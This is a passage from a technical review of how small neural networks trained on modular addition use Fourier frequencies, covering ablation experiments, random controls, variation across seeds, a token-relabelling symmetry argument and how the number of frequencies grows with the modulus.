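To remove a frequency, Rangamani used a singular value decomposition of the unembedding matrix, which splits a matrix into simple pieces ranked by size. Only 12 pieces were significant. They formed six pairs, each dominated by one frequency, so deleting a pair removed one frequency from the output. The table shows accuracy after removing each frequency alone and after removing it along with all those listed above it:

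| Frequency | Removed alone | Removed with those above |
|---|---|---|
| 47 | 100% | 100% |
| 29 | 99.9% | 100% |
| 54 | 100% | 87.3% |
| 6 | 99.4% | 28.3% |
| 15 | 100% | 6.2% |
| 20 | 99.8% | 0.885% |

The network stays above 99% accuracy when any single frequency is removed, but falls to chance (1/113, or 0.885%) when all six are removed. Testing frequencies only one at a time would have suggested that none of them mattered much. The cumulative figures come from removing the frequencies in one particular order, and a different order could give different intermediate values.

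Frequency 20 alone scores only 6.2% because slight imperfections in its wave change how the answers are ranked. A perfect cosine would rank every right answer first, but with p = 113 its lead over the nearest rival is very small. For example, if the cosine and sine parts of the wave differ in strength by more than about 6%, the top-ranked answer for some sums is a neighbour of the right one on the circle.

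Ding and colleagues found a similar pattern when they measured loss in MLPs with learned embeddings and p = 59. They removed all but one, two or three frequencies from the embedding. With one frequency the network could not do the task, with two its loss was still high, and with three its loss was close to zero.

The task does not require three frequencies, however. Ding and colleagues also tried removing frequencies before training instead of after. They identified the two frequencies that ended up strongest in a normal run, removed all the others from that run's initial embedding, and trained again. With only those two frequencies, the network reached a loss of about 10⁻⁷, and did so faster than in the original run.

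The result depended on which frequencies were kept. When two were kept at random, the network struggled and ended with at least three. When only the strongest was kept, other frequencies grew back from zero and the network ended with four. An ablation after training therefore shows what a particular set of weights depends on. Those weights developed with several frequencies present and were not trained to work with fewer.

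### Random controls

Removing part of a network usually does some damage, so an ablation needs a comparison. *Grokking Can Be Steered* provides one for MLPs with two hidden layers and p = 31, which has 15 frequencies. The researchers ranked the frequencies by their total power in the first-layer weights. They then kept or removed the top k frequencies, always leaving the constant component in place and treating the weights for a and b alike. For comparison, they did the same with k frequencies drawn at random, 20 times for each network. The table gives mean test accuracy over five seeds for ordinary backpropagation:

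| Number of frequencies, k | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the top k | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Keep k at random | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Remove the top k | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Remove k at random | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.13 |

Keeping only the four strongest frequencies gives an accuracy of 0.57, compared with 0.21 for four random ones. Removing the four strongest leaves accuracy at 0.44, compared with 0.83 after removing four random ones. In every seed, the k strongest frequencies mattered more than k random ones for every k from 2 to 14.

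Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.03, so even four random frequencies carry a useful signal. A random set of four includes about one of the top four on average, so it is not a set of unimportant frequencies. The random sets also match the top four in number but not in power. The comparison therefore shows that power in the input weights is a good guide to importance, but not that the strong frequencies matter more than their power would suggest.

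Unlike the mod-113 model, these networks have no clear division between key frequencies and the rest. Accuracy rises gradually as more frequencies are restored, and an average of 6.7 of the 15 frequencies is enough to recover 95% of the full accuracy. Networks trained with deep feedback control need 9.3.

The dependence is also more spread out across frequencies when every first-layer neuron receives a gradient of the same size. Keeping only the top four frequencies then gives 0.42, and removing them leaves 0.73. For such networks, the cut-off for a short list of "key frequencies" would be partly arbitrary.

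### Deleting neurons by frequency

Most neurons respond mainly to one frequency, so one can also remove a frequency by deleting its neurons. In a network trained on addition mod 91, McCracken and colleagues deleted randomly chosen neurons from one cluster at a time and recorded loss and accuracy. Two clusters had only four neurons each, and these neurons combined several frequencies. Deleting an entire cluster of this kind barely changed accuracy.

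McCracken and colleagues call them "fine-tuning" neurons. The name fits the result if these neurons mainly increase the margin of answers that are already correct.

They also multiplied every weight in a cluster by a random factor e^s, with s drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero. The loss stayed stable up to a standard deviation of 0.225, which typically gives factors between about 0.8 and 1.25, so the network does not depend on the precise values of individual weights.

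Deleting neurons is a less precise way to remove a frequency than filtering waves. Deleting half of a cluster can leave gaps in its phases, so that the unwanted waves no longer cancel. This may do more harm than the loss of signal alone would. Deleting the whole cluster removes both the signal and the unwanted waves.

The effect of deleting one neuron also depends on how widely the network spreads the computation. *Grokking Can Be Steered* measures how much the correct logit changes when each neuron is removed, then scores how evenly those effects are distributed. The score is 1 if all neurons have the same effect and close to 0 if one neuron accounts for nearly all of it. Over eight seeds, it averaged 0.42 with ordinary backpropagation and 0.80 with equal gradient sizes. Both kinds of network pass the same tests for Fourier structure, so their tolerance of missing neurons is weak evidence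 of which algorithm they use.

### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues repeat the logit ablations during training to get two measures of progress. For restricted loss, they keep only the constant term and the waves in a+b at the finished network's key frequencies. For excluded loss, they delete only the key frequencies and measure the loss on the training pairs.

In the mod-113 model, excluded loss fell along with training loss until about epoch 1,400, so the network was fitting its training pairs without the key frequencies. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, training and test loss stayed flat but excluded loss rose, so the network was starting to rely on the key frequencies even for pairs it had already memorised. Restricted loss began to fall in the same period, well before test loss did. Nanda and colleagues conclude that the general solution forms gradually before grokking.

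*Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (2026) reports a parallel result for accuracy in a transformer trained with AdamW. The filter kept only the five strongest pairs of Fourier components in the network's internal state:

| Training step | Accuracy with five pairs, all inputs | Ordinary test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 4.91% | 0.30% |
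| 20,000 | 19.48% | 0.29% |
| 30,000 | 70.73% | 2.08% |
| 37,000 | 100% | 100% |

At step 30,000, the filtered network gave the correct answer for most inputs, although the family of components from which the five pairs came held only 11% of the power. The network already contained this partial solution, but the rest of its state masked it.

Some of this head start could come from memorised answers, because the DFT uses all p² pairs, including the training pairs. If a network had memorised 30% of the pairs and answered the others at random, averaging its logits over all pairs with the same sum would still slightly favour the right answer. A filter that keeps waves in a+b would pass part of that advantage on to the test pairs. This effect was probably small in the mod-113 model, because restricted loss stayed high while the network memorised.

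Excluded loss also requires hindsight, because the key frequencies are identified from the finished network. Nanda and colleagues mention a version that avoids this by computing the excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies separately and taking the highest. It gave broadly similar curves.

### Limits of deletions at the output

Deleting components of the logits treats the network as a table of 1.44 million scores. A program that looked up the same scores without computing any waves would give the same results after every deletion. These ablations therefore show which patterns in the output produce the right answers, but not how the network computes those patterns. In the mod-113 model, deleting either frequency 35 or frequency 14 from the logits raises the loss, although attention heads supply products at frequency 35 and neurons have to compute those at frequency 14.

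Keeping only the waves in a+b can erase the difference between the pizza and clock mechanisms. This filter averages the logits over all pairs with the same sum, which replaces the pizza factor with its mean and turns the pizza formula into the clock formula. A pizza network would then pass the test with a lower loss than before, and its filtered logits would no longer show which mechanism it uses.

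Studying the internal computation requires intervening earlier and letting the later layers run. The results are harder to interpret because the later layers may receive inputs unlike those in training. In the mod-113 model, for example, the connection that bypasses the attention heads carries only a constant vector. Setting it to zero nevertheless raised the loss to 19.1, presumably because it shifted the point at which each ReLU neuron switches on. Replacing the vector with its average would have changed nothing. A filter inside the network should therefore normally keep the mean, as those in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* and *Grokking Can Be Steered* do.

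Frequencies can also be harder to separate inside the network than at its output. In the recurrent network, the largest piece of W_E mixes frequencies 47 and 29. Rangamani found that removing every piece related to one frequency in such a layer also weakened other frequencies and lowered accuracy. Single frequencies could be controlled cleanly only in the unembedding matrix, which acts after the network has already computed the waves in a+b.

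## How the key frequencies differ between random seeds

The key frequencies vary with the random seed, which determines a network's initial weights and usually also which pairs it trains on. With a different seed, the same architecture learns the task equally well using other frequencies, so nothing about the number 113 singles out the five key frequencies of the mod-113 model.

### Five runs with p = 113

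The table lists the key frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found in the mod-113 model and in their four other seeds. The last column gives the ratio of the largest amplitude to the smallest among the waves in a+b along the cosine directions of W_L.

| Run | Key frequencies | Strongest wave ÷ weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Mod-113 model | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 | 1.6 |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 | 3.0 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 | 3.3 |
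| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 | 3.4 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 | 1.8 |

Three frequencies occur in two runs each: 31, 42 and 52. To see whether this is more than coincidence, suppose that each run picks its frequencies at random from the 56 available. Two runs with n and m key frequencies then share nm/56 of them on average. Over all ten pairs of runs, the expected number is

(20 + 15 + 20 + 20 + 12 + 16 + 16 + 12 + 12 + 16) / 56 = 159/56 ≈ 2.8.

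The observed overlap of three is therefore what chance would produce.

Five runs are a weak test, but Nanda and colleagues also list the key frequencies of eleven other networks trained with weight decay at p = 113, six with one layer and five with two. The 16 lists have 61 entries in total. If the frequencies were random, the expected number of shared frequencies, summed over all pairs of networks, would be 31.1. The actual number is 33. No frequency appears in more than three networks.

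This count rules out a strong preference for certain frequencies, but not a mild one. If the networks could use only half of the 56 frequencies, the expected count would be about 62. If half of the frequencies were twice as likely as the other half, it would be 34.5, which is too close to the 31.1 expected with no preference to detect with 16 networks.

### A symmetry argument

When p is prime, each nonzero frequency should in theory have exactly the same chance of becoming a key frequency. This expectation comes from the structure of the task rather than from experiments.

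If m has no common factor with p, rearranging a trained network's embeddings and output weights as follows gives another network that adds correctly. The new network gives each token t the embedding that token mt (mod p) had in the old one, and gives each answer c the output weights of answer mc (mod p). On inputs a and b, it computes what the old network computed on ma and mb, so it chooses the c for which mc = ma + mb (mod p). Because m has no common factor with p, this c is a + b (mod p).

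Relabeling a network's inputs and outputs so that t takes the role of mt mod p, where m is not a multiple of p, changes its frequencies. A wave cos(2πkt/p) in the old embedding becomes cos(2πkmt/p), so frequency k becomes km mod p. For the mod-113 model and m = 8, frequency 14 becomes 112, which is the same real frequency as 1. The whole set 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 becomes 1, 54, 11, 3 and 36. The relabeled network would have exactly the same average loss over all pairs as the original.

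The argument extends to training if three conditions hold:

- The initial vectors of the tokens are exchangeable, so that permuting them gives an equally likely start. The same must be true of the output weights of the answers.
- The training pairs are a random sample.
- Any order in which the network sees them is random too.

Renaming the tokens by multiplying each one by a constant modulo p, where the constant is coprime to p, turns one possible starting point into another, equally likely one. The optimiser treats all tokens alike, so training from the renamed start gives the renamed result. A run is therefore as likely to end with frequency km as with frequency k, for any m coprime to p. If p is prime, a suitable m turns any non-constant frequency into any other, so all (p−1)/2 of them are equally likely.

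If p is composite, the frequencies need not all be equally likely, because multiplying k by m does not change the factors that k shares with p. For p = 91 = 7 × 13, the 45 frequencies fall into three families: six multiples of 7, three multiples of 13, and the other 36. Frequencies within a family must be equally likely, but frequencies in different families could have different probabilities.

The symmetry multiplies every frequency in a network by the same m, so it does not require the frequencies to be independent. When p is prime, for example, networks could contain both k and 2k more or less often than chance would predict, as long as this tendency was equally strong for every k.

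### Frequency counts over 100,000 seeds

McCracken and colleagues counted the frequencies that MLPs learned over 100,000 random seeds at p = 89 and p = 91. The distribution was uniform for both moduli, with each frequency appearing about 10,000 times. A count that large varies randomly by only about 1%, so a preference of even a few per cent would be noticeable.

Since 89 is prime, the distribution there must be uniform by the symmetry argument, so the result mainly confirms that the argument's conditions hold. The result for 91 is more informative, because multiples of 7 or 13 could have been more common than other frequencies but were not. McCracken and colleagues take this as strong evidence that networks learn the same kind of solution for prime and composite moduli. However, they found a preference for some frequencies at p = 66, so not every composite modulus gives a uniform distribution.

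Single frequencies were equally common at p = 91, but some combinations were rarer. Networks with frequency 2 were less likely to also have 1 or 4, and networks with frequency 7 were less likely to also have 14 or 42. (The figure caption prints 43, but the relation it cites holds for 42.) In each case the rarer partner is double or half the given frequency. Here 42 counts as half of 7 because 2 × 42 = 84, which is the same real frequency as 91 − 84 = 7. McCracken and colleagues conclude that networks tend to avoid frequencies related by addition or subtraction, because such frequencies raise the logits of the same wrong answers.

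A small calculation supports this explanation. Suppose a network with p = 91 uses only frequencies 1 and 2, with equal weight. The right answer scores 2, and its neighbour scores cos(2π/91) + cos(4π/91) = 1.988, so the margin is 0.012. With frequencies 1 and 10, the best wrong answer scores 1.811 and the margin is 0.19, about 16 times as large. The wave of frequency 2 is nearly at its maximum wherever the wave of frequency 1 is, so it does little to separate the closest candidates. The difference would be smaller in a network with four or five frequencies, because the other frequencies also help separate these candidates.

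The lists from Nanda and colleagues are too short to show this effect. Their 16 networks with p = 113 contain 91 pairs of frequencies. If the pairs were random, one frequency would be double the other in 3.3 pairs on average. The lists contain two such pairs, 41 with 31 and 54 with 5.

The "fine-tuning" neurons, which combine several frequencies and appear in about a quarter of the runs, are instead more likely to contain related frequencies. For example, when a network has frequency 15, multiples of 5 are more common in its fine-tuning neurons.

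McCracken and colleagues also counted how often each frequency appeared in these neurons. They regard the counts as approximate because the method sometimes includes ordinary neurons. At p = 91, the frequencies 13, 26 and 39 were less common than most. These are the multiples of 13, one of the families that can differ under the symmetry. At p = 89, the rarest were 23 and 43, but this is probably sampling noise because there can be no real difference when the modulus is prime. With about 2,200 occurrences of each frequency, the rarest of 44 would typically fall about 5% below the average by chance.

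### Initial strength in the embedding

The symmetry holds only on average over many runs. In a single run, the random starting weights favour some frequencies over others. Ding and colleagues used their MLPs with learned embeddings to investigate how far this initial advantage determines which frequencies survive.

In one experiment, 50 networks were trained from each of ten random embeddings, with different initial MLP weights and training data every time. A frequency's survival rate is the share of those 50 runs in which it became part of the final embedding. The correlation between survival rate and the frequency's initial power was 0.85.

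The differences in initial power are small, typically about 9%, so a modest head start can have a large effect on survival.

The correlation describes survival rates averaged over 50 runs, so it overstates how well one can predict a single run. Some of these rates fall between 0 and 1, so the outcome depends on the MLP weights and the training data as well as the embedding.

A correlation could reflect some other property of the embedding, so Ding and colleagues changed the initial power directly. They took the DFT of an initial embedding, scaled the coefficients of one frequency up or down, inverted the transform and trained the network as usual. The frequency survived in nearly every run when it began far above the average of the others, and rarely when it began far below. This is good evidence that initial power affects whether a frequency survives, at least when the differences are large.

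Another experiment began with embeddings constructed to have two strong frequencies and all others close to zero. The stronger of the two always survived. The weaker one survived more often when its initial power was closer to that of the stronger one. Sometimes a frequency that had started near zero grew strong instead, which initial strength cannot explain.

Ding and colleagues also measured how much the gradient and weight decay changed the power at each frequency over the first four steps. Power generally fell, but frequencies that lost less were more likely to survive. A linear classifier using both initial power and this early change separated survivors from the rest with 83.8% accuracy.

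That accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how many frequencies are in each group. If three to five of 29 frequencies survive, predicting that none will survive is right for 83% to 90% of them. The experiment with altered coefficients is therefore better evidence than the classifier.

Frequencies may also affect one another during training. Ding and colleagues first tried to describe this with the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use for predators and prey. The fit was close, but the equations had too many free parameters and became unstable when used to compute a whole trajectory. A simpler linear model worked better:

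dx_i/dt = Σ_j A_ij·x_j + b_i,

where x_i is the power at frequency i. A positive A_ij means that frequency j helps frequency i to grow, and a negative one means that it holds it back. The model still reproduced the trajectories with reasonable accuracy when most of the coefficients were zero, so each frequency seems to interact strongly with only a few others. But the coefficients come from fitting completed training runs. They summarise what happened and do not predict the survivors from the starting weights.

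### Phases and the winning frequency of a neuron

Initial phases matter as well as initial strength. He and colleagues analysed how one frequency comes to dominate a single neuron's weights in a network without attention or a learned embedding. At the start of training, the neuron's weights contain every frequency. For each frequency, let α and φ be the amplitude and phase in the input weights, and let β and ψ be the amplitude and phase in the output weights. In a trained neuron the output phase is twice the input phase, so He and colleagues define the misalignment as D = 2φ − ψ.

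For squaring neurons with small initial weights, trained on all pairs, the amplitudes at first follow

dα/dt ≈ 2p·α·β·cos D  and  dβ/dt ≈ p·α²·cos D.

If the misalignment D is near zero, both amplitudes grow. If D is more than 90°, they shrink at first. D moves towards zero, and does so faster when the amplitudes are large, so alignment and growth reinforce each other.

In this early period the equations for different frequencies are independent, so each frequency grows without affecting the others. Each grows faster as its amplitude increases, so a small lead soon becomes a large one. He et al. prove that if all frequencies in a neuron start with the same amplitude, the one with the smallest misalignment comes to dominate. They call this a lottery ticket mechanism because the random initialization already contains the winning frequency.

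With fully random starting weights, frequencies also differ in initial amplitude, and both a frequency's initial amplitude and its misalignment affect its later amplitude. He et al. confirmed this by varying the two and measuring the frequency's amplitude after 10,000 steps. The final amplitude was higher when the frequency started with a larger amplitude and less misalignment.

This explains why each neuron has one frequency, but not why a whole network keeps only a few. In He and colleagues' main experiment, with p = 23 and 512 neurons, the neurons together covered all 11 frequencies. Independent lotteries would produce this result, since each frequency would win in about 47 neurons.

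The same calculation for the mod-113 model gives about nine neurons for each of the 56 frequencies. The chance that a particular frequency would dominate none of the 512 neurons is only about 1 in 10,000. If each neuron's frequency were determined independently, nearly all 56 would remain in the network, but it has only five, so something must link the frequencies of different neurons. The shared embedding is a likely candidate, because all neurons receive the tokens through it, and none can use a frequency that weight decay has removed from it.

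### The order of the training data

Starting weights break the symmetry differently in each run, so no frequency is favoured over many seeds. A fixed order of training examples can break it in the same way every time. LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, tested this with a two-layer transformer and the prime p = 9973. The training set had 300,000 pairs, about 0.3% of the total, and each update used 256 of them. Only the order of the examples varied:

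| Order | Result |
|---|---|
| Sorted by the remainder of a divided by 99, then by a | At least 99.5% test accuracy |
| One random order, repeated every epoch | At least 99.5% test accuracy |
| A new random order every epoch | 0.30% test accuracy after 5,000 epochs |
| Sorted by the answer, a+b mod p | No generalisation |

The two successful orders reached 99.5% at epochs 487 and 659. With the sorted order, the network settled on a fundamental frequency of 101 within three epochs, then added harmonics, which are multiples of that frequency. LeDoux reports that the same fundamental appeared with every seed tested, whatever the initial weights or the selection of training pairs.

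The sorted order of the training data explains why the frequency was 101. It divides each epoch into 99 blocks, and within a block the values of a differ by multiples of 99. A wave of frequency 101 completes 99 × 101/9973 = 1.003 cycles over 99 tokens, so the values of a in a block lie within about a quarter of a turn on the circle for that frequency. The next block is shifted by about 1/99 of a turn. Each block contains about 3,000 examples, or 12 updates, so the training data move slowly around this circle once per epoch. Even at frequency 100, the values within a block would spread over almost three quarters of a turn.

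LeDoux attributes the effect to the way one update changes the next. Suppose that the network trains on batch A and then on batch B. The gradient for B is then approximately

∇L_B − η·H_B·∇L_A,

where η is the learning rate and H_B is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on B. The second term depends on which batch came before. If the order is random, these terms point in varying directions and largely cancel over many steps. If the order repeats and neighbouring batches are related, they can add up.

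Sorting the examples violates the symmetry argument's condition that the training order be random. Renaming the tokens changes which examples are next to each other, so the renamed training run is no longer as likely as the original. By the same argument, sorting the examples by 50a mod p instead of a should change the preferred frequency from 101 to 50 × 101 = 5050, which is the same real frequency as 4923. This experiment would show whether the order selects the frequency or whether 101 has some other advantage.

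The harmonics are also notable because the MLPs of McCracken and colleagues tended to avoid frequency pairs such as k and 2k. A strong signal from the order of the data may outweigh that tendency.

The effect of example order is probably small in more typical experiments. In a preliminary single-seed test with p = 97 and 26.5% of the pairs, LeDoux's network generalised when the order was reshuffled every epoch, and the two successful fixed orders were only about 20% faster. Nanda and colleagues used all training pairs in every update, so example order cannot explain the differences between their five runs.

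### Universality across seeds

Universality is the hypothesis that networks trained separately on similar tasks develop similar internal structures. Whether it holds for modular addition depends on how closely one compares the networks.

In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda generalised Fourier multiplication to other mathematical groups, such as the permutations of a list. In their account, a network represents each element of the group by a matrix and combines two elements by multiplying their matrices. For modular addition these matrices are rotations, and each frequency gives a different set of them. They found mixed evidence for universality. The networks all used representations from the same family, but which ones a network learned varied from run to run.

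Some findings also cast doubt on the claim that networks learn a common algorithm. According to McCracken and colleagues, Stander and colleagues (2024) studied networks trained on permutations under the same conditions and found a different kind of circuit, based on cosets (equal-sized sets of related elements). Zhong and colleagues' clock and pizza networks raised a similar doubt for modular addition. McCracken and colleagues responded by looking for universality at the more abstract level of their approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

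For a prime modulus, the choice of a single frequency is superficial. Renaming the tokens would turn a network that used only frequency 14 into one that used only frequency 1.

Renaming the tokens cannot always turn one set of several frequencies into another. There are 3,819,816 ways to choose five frequencies from 56, and renaming turns each set into only 55 others, so the sets fall into 68,211 families that renaming cannot connect. Two networks with five key frequencies each will therefore rarely be the same network with its tokens renamed, and their margins between right and wrong answers can differ.

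Comparing logits can make two networks look less alike than they are. The waves cos(w_k(a+b−c)) at different frequencies are uncorrelated over all combinations of a, b and c. The mod-113 model and the network from seed 2 have no key frequency in common, so their fitted logits have a correlation of zero, although both networks answer correctly and fit the same formula.

The mod-113 model and seed 4 share only frequency 42. Given the amplitudes that Nanda and colleagues report, the correlation between the two models' fitted logits would be about 0.31. A low correlation between seeds is therefore compatible with a common algorithm, so checking for one means comparing the form of the logits instead. The five runs agree closely in form, since a single wave in a+b fits every key direction of W_L well.

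All five runs had finished memorising their training pairs by about epoch 1,400, but the later stages of grokking began and ended at different times in different runs.

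## How the number of frequencies depends on the modulus and the architecture

The number of frequencies grows slowly with the modulus and depends much more on the architecture. The mod-113 model uses five of its 56 frequencies, and the other networks Nanda and colleagues analysed use two to nine. For a prime modulus, one frequency is enough to rank the right answer first, but MLPs with one hidden layer and no learned embedding use every frequency.

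### Why several frequencies help

With p = 113, a single cosine makes the right answer's logit only 1 − cos(2π/113) ≈ 0.0015 higher than the highest wrong logit. Changing the frequency changes which wrong answer has the highest logit, but not the size of this gap. For frequency 14, it is the answer off by 8, because 14 × 8 = 112 is one less than 113.

A second frequency helps if its wave is low where the first is high. Nanda and colleagues illustrate this with the key frequencies of the mod-113 model. At an offset of 8 from the right answer, the wave of frequency 35 is near its minimum and almost cancels the wave of frequency 14. At an offset of 16 both waves are high, but the wave of frequency 52 is at −0.65 (the paper prints −0.56). The table gives the values for all five frequencies:

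| Offset from the right answer | k = 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 16 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

With equal weights, no wrong answer scores more than 2.59, so the right answer leads by 2.41, more than 1,500 times the lead from a single cosine.

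A network could also increase its lead by making its cosines larger. To reach a loss as low as the mod-113 model's, it needs a lead of about 15 logits. A single cosine would need an amplitude of about 9,700, while five equal cosines would need an amplitude of 6.2 each. Weight decay penalises the large weights that the single cosine would require.

However, the benefit of extra frequencies levels off. If all 56 had equal weight, the right answer would score 56 and every wrong answer −0.5, a lead of 1.01 per frequency. The five key frequencies give a lead of 0.48 per frequency, so for the same total amplitude they provide almost half the lead that all 56 would.

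McCracken and colleagues occasionally found networks with a single frequency, at the edge of the range of training settings they searched. In these networks, the correct answer's logit was about 2.8 higher than the next highest on average, which implies a loss of at least 0.06.

### How many random frequencies are enough

McCracken and colleagues estimated how many frequencies a network needs for a given lead. They assume that every neuron has a single frequency and that each of the m frequencies in the network adds a wave cos(w_k(a+b−c)) of amplitude 1 to the logits. They also assume that the frequencies are random. Their theorem involves two numbers between 0 and 1: δ, the required lead per frequency, and ρ, the required probability of success. If

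m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1),

then with probability at least ρ the right answer leads every wrong answer by more than δm.

The proof has three main steps:

1. Replace 1 − cos θ with θ²/2, which is accurate for small angles. The lead over a wrong answer is then half the sum of its m squared angles, so a close rival is an answer for which all m angles are near zero.
2. Treat the m frequencies, each divided by p, as a random point in an m-dimensional cube. Each offset rules out a set of small balls in the cube, and their total volume limits the probability of failure.
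3. Simplify the volume with Stirling's approximation and solve for m.

These approximations make the result closer to a heuristic than a strict guarantee, and the appendix uses the word "heuristic". Step 1 slightly overestimates the lead, because θ²/2 is larger than 1 − cos θ, and Step 3 overestimates the risk of failure.

If δ = π/e³ ≈ 0.156 and ρ = ½, the condition reduces to m > ln p. For p = 113, ln p is 4.7, so five random frequencies should have at least an even chance of giving a lead above 0.78. Without Stirling's approximation, the same calculation gives a chance of about 90%. The five frequencies of the mod-113 model have a considerably larger lead of about 2.4, or 0.48 per frequency. By the formula, it would take 11 random frequencies to have an even chance of matching that lead per frequency.

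McCracken and colleagues point out that ln p is about 4.5 for p = 89 and 91, which matches the counts in their networks. This match depends on the choice of δ and ρ. For p = 113, requiring a 90% chance instead of an even one raises the threshold from 4.7 to 6.3. The logarithmic growth does not depend on these choices, so it is a more robust prediction than any particular count.

A pigeonhole argument shows that the number of frequencies, m, must grow at least in proportion to ln p to keep the lead per frequency from shrinking as p grows. Each of the p offsets has an angle for each of the m frequencies. Dividing the circle for each frequency into N equal arcs gives N^m combinations of arcs. If N^m is less than p, two offsets must share a combination, and their difference is an offset whose angles are all within 1/N of a turn from zero. So some wrong answer always has all its angles within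 about p^(−1/m) of a turn from zero, and the lead per frequency is at most about 2π²·p^(−2/m). With one frequency and p = 113, this gives the 0.0015 found above. The limit shrinks toward zero as p grows unless m grows at least in proportion to ln p.

### Counts at different moduli

The lists of key frequencies from Nanda and colleagues give these counts:

| Networks | Key frequencies | Mean | ln p |
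|---|---|---|---|
| p = 53 | 3–4 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| p = 109 | 4–5 | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| p = 113, mod-113 model and four other seeds | 3–5 | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| p = 113, 40–90% of pairs in training | 2–5 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| p = 113, two layers | 3–5 | 3.8 | 4.7 |
| p = 113, dropout | 5–9 | 7.2 | 4.7 |

Apart from the dropout networks, the means are a little below ln p. The amount of training data has no clear effect. As it increases from 40% to 90% of the pairs, the counts are 4, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 4. The network with two listed frequencies, 38 and 41, is the one whose logits fitted the formula poorly. Equal waves at these two frequencies would give a lead of only 0.15, which is another reason to suspect that the list is incomplete.

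The difference between p = 53 and p = 109 is in the expected direction, but weight decay changed along with the modulus. The networks at p = 53 never generalised with the usual weight decay of 1, so Nanda and colleagues raised it to 5. They suggest that so few pairs can be memorised with such small weights that milder decay does not favour the general rule. Stronger weight decay can itself reduce the number of frequencies. In the MLPs of Ding and colleagues, the number of surviving frequencies fell gradually as weight decay increased from zero.

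At p = 401, networks trained on 30% of the pairs generalised without grokking at every weight decay tried between 0.3 and 8. Networks trained on 20% also did, but those trained on 5% or 10% memorised and never generalised. Nanda and colleagues attribute the immediate generalisation to the larger training set. The number of pairs cannot be the whole explanation, because the networks trained on 5% had about 8,000 pairs, twice as many as the mod-113 model. Nanda and colleagues list no key frequencies for p = 401.

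McCracken and colleagues trained networks on a much wider range of moduli, from 3 to 4,999 for MLPs and from 7 to 4,013 for transformers, including primes, powers of 2 and numbers with many factors. In every architecture, a logarithmic curve closely fitted the number of frequencies. At p = 4,999 there are 2,499 possible frequencies, but ln p is only 8.5.

In these experiments, width and weight decay also changed with the modulus. The number of MLP neurons was eight times the modulus, and weight decay fell from 0.005 at the smallest moduli to 0.0000005 at the largest. Since both affect the number of frequencies, the slope of the curve partly reflects these choices. Ding and colleagues varied only the modulus, over a narrower range of 17 to 97, and the average number of frequencies over 100 trials still rose.

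### Exact and approximate cosets

A frequency that shares a factor with a composite modulus p places the tokens at fewer than p positions on its circle, as frequency 35 does at p = 91. At p = 66, frequency 11 repeats every six tokens, so tokens 0, 6, 12, ..., 60 form a coset that shares one position. This frequency can therefore give only the answer's remainder modulo 6.

With p = 67, frequency 11 shares no factor with the modulus, so every token has its own position on the circle. The wave still nearly repeats every six tokens, because 11 × 6 = 66 is one short of 67. If the wave is 1 at token 0, it is 0.996 at token 6. McCracken and colleagues call a run of tokens spaced this way an approximate coset. Formally, for a frequency f whose largest common factor with p is g, it is the set of tokens within a few steps of a token c in either direction, where the step size is the inverse of f/g modulo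 p/g.

With exact cosets, a network could use the Chinese Remainder Theorem directly. For p = 66, frequencies 11 and 6 would give the remainders modulo 6 and 11, which together determine the answer. This method needs at most log₂ p frequencies, because p has at most log₂ p prime factors. It does not apply to a prime modulus, which cannot be split into smaller factors.

For plain cosines, exact cosets do not give a larger lead. With p = 91, the waves at frequencies 7 and 13 take 13 and 7 values. The best wrong answer has the right remainder modulo 7 and is off by one modulo 13, so it scores 1 + cos(2π/13) ≈ 1.89. The correct answer scores 2, a lead of 0.11. Frequencies 1 and 10, which share no factor with 91, give a lead of 0.19.

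The evidence on whether networks are biased toward exact cosets is mixed. McCracken and colleagues trained 5,000 networks at p = 66, with one and four hidden layers, and found a bias toward exact cosets in MLPs and in both kinds of transformer. Their MLPs at p = 91 showed no such bias.

The size of the factors may explain the difference. At p = 66, frequencies 22 and 33 produce waves with only three and two values, and networks that learned them used far fewer neurons for them than for other frequencies. In the MLPs, a single wave also fitted these neurons especially well. Such a wave should need fewer neurons because there are fewer positions to distinguish. At p = 91, the simplest wave has seven values, so the reduction in neurons would be smaller. McCracken and colleagues leave open why only some coset frequencies need fewer neurons.

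They treat both results as support for their approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem, and take the preference at p = 66 as a sign that networks tend towards the behavior of the exact theorem. An account that fits either result gains little support from them. Their proof that neurons activate on approximate cosets also nearly restates the definition, because any cosine is positive on one continuous half of its circle, and the tokens there always form an approximate coset.

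Results for composite moduli are clearer evidence against networks using the exact theorem. Networks trained on these moduli often learned only one frequency that shared a factor with the modulus p, alongside others that did not. Exact remainders from that one frequency could not determine the answer, so the other frequencies must have contributed.

In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network of 1,024 squaring neurons at p = 15. The neurons spread almost evenly over all seven non-constant frequencies, including 3, 5 and 6, which share a factor with 15. They also proved that, from suitable random starting weights, each neuron is equally likely to end up with any of these frequencies. When Ding and colleagues included composite moduli, the number of frequencies in their MLPs varied more but still tended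 to rise with p.

### Networks that use every frequency

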